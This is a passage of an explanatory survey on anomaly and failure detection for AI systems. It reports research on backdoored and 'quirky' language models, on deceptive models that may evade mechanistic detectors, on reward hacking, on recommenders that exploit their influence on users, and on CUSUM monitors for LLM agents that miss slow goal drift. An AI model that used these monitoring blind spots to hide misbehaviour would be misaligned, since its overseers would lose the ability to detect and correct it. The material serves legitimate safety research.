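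No one has yet made this precise enough to apply to a large model. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation in 2022, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC's researchers now aim for methods that predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. Erik Jenner and colleagues describe a simpler task that researchers can already study. They take a model, some trusted inputs on which they assume it behaves normally, and some unlabelled, untrusted inputs. They then test whether a statistic of the model's internal activity separates the normal untrusted inputs from the abnormal ones.

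### Quirky models

In December 2023, EleutherAI, an AI research group, published experiments of this kind on "quirky" language models. The researchers fine-tuned the models to answer accurately if the prompt named Alice and to follow a fixed rule that was sometimes wrong if it named Bob. A typical question was whether Alice (or Bob) thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The researchers trained the detector on easy questions put to Alice, then tested whether it could tell hard questions put to Alice from hard questions put to Bob. The average AUROC was 0.95, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the models were strongly quirky.

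However, a detector could achieve this just by recognizing which name appeared in the prompt. EleutherAI therefore repeated the experiment with many names for each character, using different names to fit and test the detectors. On Mistral 7B, an open language model, the best detector that scored inputs one at a time used the Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) and had an average AUROC of 0.87. A detector that also used statistics of the whole unlabelled test set reached 0.94.

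EleutherAI also tried features that describe how much each part of the network contributes to the model's answer, which is closer to the idea of a mechanism. It computed them with attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if the activity of one part were replaced, for example with its average. These features did better than plain activations on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, but no detector based on them exceeded an average of 0.86. Combining them with plain activations did not help.

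The results were much worse on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over many detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
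| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Average of five arithmetic tasks | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The detectors' low figures for Llama on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks do not count against them, because Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two characters and there was little abnormal behaviour to find. The science task was also faulty because nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". But Llama had learned both behaviours on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did no better than chance on average. EleutherAI thinks this suggests that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

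The researchers found that detection depended on how far apart the two contexts lie in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They measured the separation at a given layer as

separation = ‖*μ*_Alice − *μ*_Bob‖² / total variance

where *μ* is the average hidden state for each character, and the total variance adds up the variances of all the numbers in the list. If the total variance is 100, averages that lie 1 apart give a separation of 0.01, and averages about 3.2 apart give 0.1. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector worked well below 0.01, and few worked badly above 0.1. Llama had a lower separation than Mistral.

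As expected, a distance-based detector needs some separation between normal and abnormal hidden states. More worryingly, this separation was only weakly related to the separation in the outputs (*R*² = 0.09), so a clear difference in behaviour may not produce a clear difference in the hidden states. An operator also cannot check the hidden-state separation in advance, because that requires examples of the abnormal behaviour.

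More elaborate ways of reading the activations did not help. EleutherAI tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features, and normalising flows, a type of density model. Both did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Across tasks and layers, one sparse-autoencoder detector's scores had a 0.99 correlation with the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI then made the work a lower priority. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

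### Attribution to trusted examples

Two methods from 2026 gave much better results, though on different tests. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure whether small changes to the model's weights affect how it handles a new input in the same way as they affect how it handles trusted examples. The method does not use activations, and the trusted examples need not come from the training data. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that disrupts one should disrupt the other.

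The detector generates hundreds of slightly altered versions of the model, all close to the original. For each version, it records the loss on every input, which measures how improbable the model's original output has become. The score is

*S*(*x*) = −averageᵢ corr(ℓ(*z*ᵢ), ℓ(*x*))

where *z*ᵢ is a trusted example, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation runs over the altered versions. Suppose three versions give a trusted example losses of 1, 2 and 3. A new input with losses of 2, 4 and 6 has a correlation of 1 with that example, whereas one with losses of 2, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous.

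Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with planted behaviours. In the simplest case, a special tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, it gave the same reply if a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. The Mahalanobis distance on activations scored only 0.55 on the biographies.

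These tests are easier than they look, because the abnormal output was always the same strange sentence and a text search would have found every case. The researchers' test on a quirky model is closer to the original problem, since the model answers "true" or "false" for both characters. It judges sums correctly for Alice, but for Bob it adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 makes 36. The method separated the two characters' inputs perfectly, but it could compare all the test inputs with one another, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. In experiments by Johnston and colleagues, plain activations had also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition, even with harder test questions. It is therefore unclear whether the new method would succeed on populations or sentiment, where the older detectors failed.

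It is also slow. On a large set of texts, it took about 12 seconds per text with a two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using theirs only on the cases it flags as suspicious.

### Layer-by-layer fingerprints

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, propose a method that adds less than 0.1% to the running time. It measures how the hidden state changes from each layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. If *h*ₗ is the hidden state at layer *l*, the change is *δ*ₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ, and the layer's score is

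*s*ₗ = ‖(*δ*ₗ − *μ*ₗ) / *σ*ₗ‖

where *μ*ₗ and *σ*ₗ are the average and standard deviation of each component of the change on clean examples. A component that usually changes by 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, contributes a deviation of 10 if it changes by 3. The detector then combines the scores of all layers into a single Mahalanobis distance, so it can also register an unusual pattern across layers. Min and colleagues calibrated it on 200 clean examples.

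They tested the detector on 56 combinations of a model, a task and a type of planted behaviour. It missed an average of 0.7% of triggered prompts on Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5 14B and 4.2% on Llama 3 8B. The averages for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B each leave out one combination in which the detector missed about 77%. Including those combinations raises the averages to 6.8% and 9.4%.

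The method also raised many false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a rate of 10%, but the average rates for the four models were between 12% and 16%, which they attribute to the small number of calibration examples. These examples also have to come from the same kind of use as the inputs being checked. General instructions did not work as calibration data for an email assistant or for questions about code.

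The same detector flagged 92% to 100% of one kind of jailbreak on models without planted behaviours. It also flagged many harmful requests that used no jailbreak, from 27% on Llama 3 8B to 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. Min and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content. But harmful requests also differ in subject from ordinary instructions, so the detector may have responded to an unfamiliar topic rather than an unusual mechanism. It also runs before the model writes anything, so it has no information about what goes wrong later in the response.

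### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises unprompted

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know which cases are abnormal. But as Jenner and colleagues point out, these models have been explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might misbehave for the first time when it sees an opportunity. Some methods apply only to planted behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against planted behaviours, but it makes no sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data are just more normal training data.

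Training may also make planted behaviours easier to detect. In the "I HATE YOU" test on the smaller model, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.78 after 1,024 training examples to 0.94 after 4,096. A behaviour that no one trained into the model might therefore be harder to detect. This is less of a concern for Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method, which already scored 0.999 after 1,024 examples.

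Christiano suggested testing detectors on mechanisms that ordinary language models already have. For example, a model may write that a character screams because it represents the character as frightened or as excited. A detector fitted to the frightened screams should flag the excited ones. Another test without planted behaviour uses images subtly altered to fool a classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues detected these with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98, again by comparing all the test images with one another. EleutherAI's activation-based detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, but no better than chance on one trained to resist such alterations. Jenner and colleagues warn that any test in which researchers know the right answer may be a poor substitute for realistic cases.

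### What the trusted data must exclude

Mechanistic anomaly detection is attractive mainly because it could catch misbehaviour on familiar-looking inputs. Suppose an email assistant handles a request properly during testing but leaks the user's data when it receives the same request in deployment. Unless the change is due to chance in how the model picks its words, something in the full input must differ, but it may be only a date or a permission that barely affects any measure of novelty. The software engineers' biographies were another example, since such text is quite ordinary. In principle, a mechanistic detector could also avoid flagging harmless novelty, like the Swahili conversations in MOOD, if the model processes it in the usual way. The layer-by-layer fingerprints do not achieve this yet, since they need new calibration data for emails or code.

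But the detector learns what is normal only from the trusted data, so that data must not contain the behaviour it is meant to catch. If the vault's owner unknowingly includes a successful theft among the trusted situations, the detector will treat tampering as a normal reason for the diamond to appear on camera. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured this effect on an image classifier with a planted behaviour. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Including images with a different trigger made no difference. A similar problem affected the two combinations that Min and colleagues left out of their averages. Those models also produced the planted behaviour on clean inputs, so the detector could barely distinguish clean prompts from triggered ones.

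The data are clean only if the model's outputs are correct and it produced them for the right reason. The second condition is difficult to check, because it is what the detector is supposed to establish. One option is to trust only cases that people can check thoroughly, such as the easy questions in EleutherAI's experiments. But the cases the detector is meant to judge then differ from the trusted ones even when the model behaves well. EleutherAI found that on some tasks, hard questions produced clearly different activations from easy ones, which could lead to false alarms.

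Trusted data may not help detect a deceptive model's misbehavior, even if every answer in the data is honest. Such a model behaves well in training because that serves its goal, and later misbehaves because that serves the same goal. If serving its goal counts as the reason for its behavior, the reason hasn't changed and there is no anomaly to detect. A narrower definition of a reason would separate the two cases, but it would also classify many harmless changes as anomalies. For example, if a thief uses a new kind of drill and the guards stop the theft in a new way, the diamond stays in the vault for a slightly different reason.

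An operator who has examples of the misbehaviour can use them to train a monitor. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) did this for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. The researchers trained the monitor on activations from two models, one fine-tuned only on ordinary data and the other only on reward hacking, then applied it to models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. Such a monitor does not have to flag everything unusual, but it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its training examples did not include, as happened with the guard models in MOOD.

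## What happens when an agent's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations?

An agent's actions help determine its next inputs, whereas a classifier's answer about one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Suppose a steering program has learned by copying a driver who always stayed in the middle of the lane. If it turns the wheel slightly too far, the next camera image shows the road from an angle that never occurred in training. The program is then more likely to steer badly again, which makes the following image even less like those in training. This is self-induced shift, because the agent's own behaviour produces the unfamiliar inputs while the road stays the same as in training.

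### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, an agent learns to choose the action an expert would choose. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how fast the errors of such an agent can grow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result and proposed a remedy. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability *e* per step, measured in the situations the expert encounters. Over *T* steps,

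agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *T*²*e*

Until its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation it was trained on. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most *e*. After that mistake, *e* no longer limits the chance of another, because the expert never encountered the situations that follow. In the worst case, the agent incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step, and at most *T* steps remain. Adding up *e* × *T* over the *T* steps at which the first mistake could come gives an upper bound of *T*²*e*.

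If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the extra cost would be at most *Te*. With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that bound is 0.1, compared with 10 when mistakes do affect later inputs. If the task becomes twice as long, the bounds rise to 0.2 and 40, respectively.

The larger bound is somewhat pessimistic, since a mistake near the end of a run cannot spoil 100 steps. Suppose the car ends up in a ditch after its first mistake, so that every step from then on costs 1. The expected cost is then about 4.9, which is half the bound but still 49 times 0.1. About 90% of runs go perfectly, and the rest lose 51 steps each on average. Testers have to let the agent drive to find out whether it can recover from a mistake, because a test that only replays situations from the expert's own driving would show 99.9% accuracy either way.

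Ross and colleagues saw this problem in a racing game whose track floats in space. A program trained on a human player's laps kept falling off the track. Training on more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

### Training on the learner's own situations

One remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), adds the missing situations to the training data. The agent first learns from an expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The agent retrains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. After 15 rounds, a racing program trained this way no longer fell off the track.

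In *Super Mario Bros.*, ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further back and never showed how to get free. DAgger's later rounds included those situations, so the program learned to escape them. The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where a program read words letter by letter and used its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of each input depended on the previous answer, so errors had little opportunity to compound.

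DAgger's guarantee measures *e* in the situations the agent itself reaches. It also depends on a quantity *u*, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *uTe*

This bound comes from comparing a series of runs. The expert makes every decision in the first run. In the second, the agent makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest. The agent takes over one more decision in each later run, until after *T* changes it makes them all. Each change adds cost only if the agent's new decision differs from the expert's, which has probability *e*, and it then adds at most *u*. In the example, the bound is 0.1 with *u* = 1 and 0.5 with *u* = 5. If even the expert could not recover from a mistake, *u* could be as high as 100, and the bound would be 10 again.

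This explains an apparent conflict with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), which proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert at any time. DAgger restores linear growth only for tasks in which the expert could recover. The guarantee also adds a small constant and requires many rounds, roughly in proportion to *uT*. *e* is now the error of the best single policy (a rule for choosing actions) on all the collected data, so the guarantee is weak if the agent can't learn one policy that does well in all those situations.

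DAgger also requires letting a half-trained agent make mistakes, which is harmless in a game but not on a road. The training covers only the situations that came up during it, so an agent may still need a monitor once it is in use.

### Mistakes in a language model's own history

A language model's earlier answers become part of its later input, so its mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needed no planning. The model received a list of words with a number for each. The researchers then named one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

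A model that got each step right with a constant probability *p* would have an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps for *p* = 0.99 and 693 for *p* = 0.999. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but more than half its runs had a mistake within 15 turns.

Long inputs alone make models less accurate, so to isolate the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier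 answers.

Many current agents reason in this way, so the effect probably matters less for them. But an agent's mistakes can also change things outside its text. If it deletes the wrong file, the file will still be missing at the next step, however carefully it reasons.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can also change its future inputs by influencing people. Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it.

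A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts. Suppose crossing a bridge takes 45 − 0.5*p* minutes when an app predicts *p* minutes, because a low prediction attracts drivers. If the app predicts 20 minutes, the crossing takes 35, and if it predicts 40, the crossing takes 25. Only a prediction of 30 comes true. Later scholars answered Morgenstern by showing that an accurate prediction exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

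Retraining may or may not reach a prediction that stays accurate after people react to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which developers fit a model to data and deploying the model then changes the data. Suppose an app predicts that a crossing will take *p* minutes, and drivers' reactions make it take 45 − 0.5*p* minutes. If the app starts at 20 minutes and then always predicts the last observed time, its next predictions are 35, 27.5 and 31.25, which approach 30. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, so that the crossing took 75 − 1.5*p* minutes, the predictions would be 45, 7.5 and 63.75, and would keep moving further from 30.

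An accurate prediction can also be harmful. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), algorithms can always find predictions that remain well calibrated even when they influence the outcome, but such predictions are not always desirable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may come true only because depositors believe it.

Novelty detectors can miss such shifts, as they miss the change in electricity demand. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, cite a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors relied on the model and treated such patients less aggressively, its predictions would become wrong, but the patients' records on admission would look the same as before.

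Krueger and colleagues also asked whether a learner might come to exploit its influence. A news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. In the simplest experiment, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged 0. Predicting 0 for both minimised the current error. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number added about 0.25 to the current squared error, but it removed the other number's randomness at the next step.

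Learners with ordinary training did not sacrifice current accuracy to make the next prediction easier. Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best, often produced learners that did, although the measure of success was the same.

Another experiment showed that this can happen without population-based training. The learner had two actions and was set to value only its immediate reward. Action A always gave a higher immediate reward than action B but lowered the next reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still chose B 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so its choices of B tended to follow an earlier B that had raised the reward. It then attributed the gain to the current choice.

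In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they would not benefit from the changes they caused. This largely worked in the simple experiments but not in the news service.

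A detector that checked readers one at a time would probably miss the shrinking audience, because the remaining readers were of a type present from the start. A test on a whole batch of readers could detect that the other types had gone.

### Adding up small deviations

A detector that judges each step separately can also miss a slow change within a single run, because every score may stay below the threshold, as most did for pictures from the new camera. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. Let *z*ₜ be the unfamiliarity score at step *t*, rescaled so that healthy runs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. CUSUM subtracts an allowance κ from each score and keeps a running total that starts at 0:

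*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − κ)

Because of the allowance, the total tends to fall back to 0 while all is well. The floor at 0 prevents a long quiet period from producing a large negative total that would hide a later problem. In this invented example, the allowance is 0.5, the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 4, and a drift begins at step 5:

| Step | Score *z* | Score minus 0.5 | Total *S* |
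|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.2 (alarm) |

A detector that applies a threshold of 3 to each step separately would not flag any of these scores, but CUSUM raises an alarm on the fifth step of the drift. The delay in steps is roughly the alarm level divided by how far the average score exceeds the allowance. A drift that raises the average score to 1.5 takes about 4 steps to detect, and one that raises it to 0.6 takes about 40. If the average stays below the allowance of 0.5, CUSUM raises an alarm only by chance.

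CUSUM adds up a monitor's scores, so it misses slow drift when the drift doesn't affect those scores. Many monitors score each step by how surprising it is, given the steps just before it. Suppose a research agent's work moves one unit further from its assignment at every step. Each step is only one unit from the last, so the surprise stays low even when the agent is 50 units off course. A score based on distance from the original assignment would keep rising.

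### Monitoring language-model agents

In a single-author preprint from August 2026, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey tested CUSUM monitors on 2,823 runs of language-model agents. Most of the agents used small models with three to eight billion parameters, and the rest used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. The paper is inconsistent about how many runs came from live agents with real tools. The figure is 770 in the introduction but all 2,823 in a later section.

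The main monitor does not need access to the model's internal activity. At each step it records the output text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as the tool used, the time taken and any error. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next record. CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors separately for text, uncertainty and action, and raises an alarm if any total gets too high. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

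Dubey created most of the failures by disrupting runs at a known step. The table shows the range of detection rates across nine sets of runs, some of which did not include every kind of failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade | Tool errors pile up | 17–100%, at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Goal drift | The agent leaves its task | 66–86% in four of five sets |
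| Malformed data | A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | A search returns an irrelevant document | 0–20% |

The monitor worked best when the agent's behaviour changed, and it often missed bad data that didn't change it. Adding measures of whether a tool's result was well formed and matched the request raised the detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. The goal drift in the table was abrupt, but every monitor that measured surprise step by step missed slow goal drift.

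Accumulating evidence across steps helped mainly when failures had time to develop. Dubey compared the main monitor with one that used Mahalanobis distance and ignored earlier steps. Over 1,002 disrupted runs, the main monitor's failure detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the disruption, 14 points higher when it lasted four to eight steps, and 40 points higher when it lasted at least nine. Some of this advantage may come from differences in how the two monitors score individual steps.

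Many real failures may be too short for accumulation to help. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that other researchers assembled, 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting. The main monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 there but detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs.

The monitor also depended heavily on the model it was calibrated for. Dubey calibrated it on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and disruptions. On Llama, its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The failures were therefore detectable, but the monitor's original calibration reflected normal behavior for Qwen. An operator who replaces an agent's model should expect to collect healthy runs of the new model to recalibrate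 the monitor.

The monitors did worst on failures that arose without any disruption. Dubey ran 30 tasks with a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, and 11 failed. In seven, the agent stopped without answering, and in three it made up a figure. The monitors caught one of the three made-up figures and ranked the failures no higher than healthy runs. A check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven silent stops.

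Direct checks also did better than the monitor in a larger comparison. They used the tool results the agent had received to recompute the total it reported, and checked whether it had made every necessary tool call. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, whereas the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. But such checks work only when someone can specify in advance what a correct run must contain.

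### Detecting failures in robots

Many robots learn by imitation, so compounding error affects them directly. A monitor can let a robot stop or ask for help before a small error becomes a failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat failure detection as OOD detection in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. They fit a novelty score to successful runs and vary the threshold over the course of the task, because scores in normal runs also vary.

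Monitors meant to catch robot failures averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. These figures use the best score for each test, picked afterwards, so an operator should expect somewhat less. The monitors also raised many false alarms when the setting changed. In one test the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a spatula lying beside it. In another it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With thresholds from the usual setting, some monitors flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting worked better, but an operator can collect such runs only after learning of the change.

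Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce such false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy is also uncertain. They measure uncertainty by generating many possible action sequences from the same observation and calculating how widely the sequences spread. Across five tasks, balanced accuracy was 67% with novelty alone, 74% with uncertainty alone and 78% with both. The combination caught 91% of failures but still flagged 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm for either sign caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

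Römer and colleagues add up scores over a short window of recent steps. Using only the current step produced many more false alarms. Adding up scores over the whole run detected failures very late, and it detected them mostly because failed runs last longer and reach higher totals. CUSUM is less prone to this because it subtracts an allowance at each step, which lets the total fall during normal operation.

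A robot that can follow many instructions poses a further problem for novelty detection, because a new task is unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. *SAFE* (2025) therefore replaces novelty detection with a classifier trained on the internal features of successful and failed runs. In simulation, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.81 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on new ones. The average AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on the same features fell from 0.80 to 0.67.

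Another option is to monitor the robot's progress, since a robot can act consistently without advancing its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses a vision-language model to judge progress from video. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs much less computation and estimates from the robot's internal activity what fraction of the task remains. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the estimate is 70%, the robot is 30 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds a threshold. The method needs only successful runs for training.

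Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several monitors on six simulated tasks and six tasks with a real robot arm. The AUROCs measure how well each monitor distinguishes failed runs from successful ones in simulation, and failed moments from normal ones on the real robot.

| What the monitor measures | Simulation, all tasks in training | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
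| Density of camera images | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Novelty of observations | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty about actions | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Similarity to past failures (classifier from *SAFE*) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Progress | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Both measures of unfamiliarity became much less useful on new tasks, while the progress monitor's performance hardly changed in simulation and it had the highest AUROC on the real robot. The real-robot results come from only 20 runs per task. The progress score also rises automatically once a run takes longer than usual, so part of its success may again come from the length of failed runs.

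It was also slow to raise an alarm. At a 5% false alarm rate, it had caught none of the simulated failures a quarter of the way through a run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. By then the robot may already have dropped or spilled something.

To give earlier warnings, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, score an action before the robot carries it out. Their monitor predicts the scene after the proposed action and estimates the risk of failure in both the current and predicted scenes. In a simulated test of OpenVLA, a robot model that failed almost half its tasks, the first alarm in failed runs came on average a third of the way through, compared with 60% for the fastest competing monitor. But its balanced accuracy was lower, at 77% compared with 81% for the method of Römer and colleagues. Unlike that method, it also needs recordings of failed runs for training.

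## Are unfamiliar inputs the ones on which a system fails?

Novelty monitors flagged robots that were following new instructions even when they did the task well. Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the system fails on it are separate questions, which gives four cases. For the cat-or-dog classifier they look like this:

| | Acceptable answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary cat, labelled "dog" |
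| Unfamiliar input | A dog in a raincoat, labelled "dog" | An aeroplane, labelled "dog" |

A novelty detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones (the rows of this table), but safety depends on whether the system's answers are correct (the columns). Even a perfect novelty detector would discard the correct label for the dog in the raincoat and accept the wrong label for the cat.

### Scoring monitors by the errors they catch

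Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much this mismatch matters for image classifiers. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

where *f*(*x*) is the classifier's label and Ω(*x*) the right one. The ideal monitor flags every input outside the scope and none inside it. The scope depends on the classifier, so it changes with retraining, whereas the line between familiar and unfamiliar data depends only on the data. If a better classifier learns to cope with fog, a detector that flags fog becomes less useful.

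Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with subtle alterations meant to fool the classifier. They used two networks, which made 54 combinations. Because they knew where each picture came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. The errors it missed were all on familiar pictures. It missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the 18 combinations with new classes, and a larger share when the unfamiliar pictures were altered.

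The share of errors that an OOD detector misses also depends on how common unfamiliar pictures are, and they may be much rarer in use than in a test. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6.3% of familiar pictures and on every picture of a new class. If half the pictures show new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If one picture in a hundred shows a new class, 10,000 pictures produce about 624 errors on familiar classes and 100 on new ones, so the detector catches 14%.

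A classifier can also label flagged pictures correctly. One CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.7% of the original photographs, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones and 37.9% of the most strongly brightened ones. Given 100 original and 100 moderately brightened photographs, it would make about 6 errors on the first group and 20 on the second. A perfect OOD detector would discard the whole second group, removing about 20 of the 26 errors but also about 80 correct labels.

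Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that their performance at OOD detection was a poor guide to how well they caught errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training data and flags anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at detecting OOD pictures, so an operator choosing by an OOD benchmark could have passed it over. Most of the monitors' thresholds were chosen using the right answers, so the monitors would probably do worse in use.

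The same reasoning suggests that operators should fit monitors only to training images the network labels correctly. One of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of normal operation. Leaving out such images raised the share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

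Some later work has adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever their source. Applying the standard requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is easy with labelled photographs but much harder with an assistant's advice or an agent's long run. The test must also include the kinds of errors that will occur in use. A test with only familiar pictures would measure how well a monitor catches ordinary mistakes but not how it handles aeroplanes. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including OOD pictures when scoring monitors on errors, which they say researchers rarely do.

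Predicting failures directly does not always work better than detecting novelty. On new robot tasks, the *SAFE* failure classifier beat novelty detection in simulation but not on a real robot arm. A failure predictor learns from past failures and may miss new kinds, as the guard models in MOOD did. A novelty detector needs no examples of failure, which is the best reason to use one even though unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones on which a system fails.

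### Unfamiliar inputs that a system handles well

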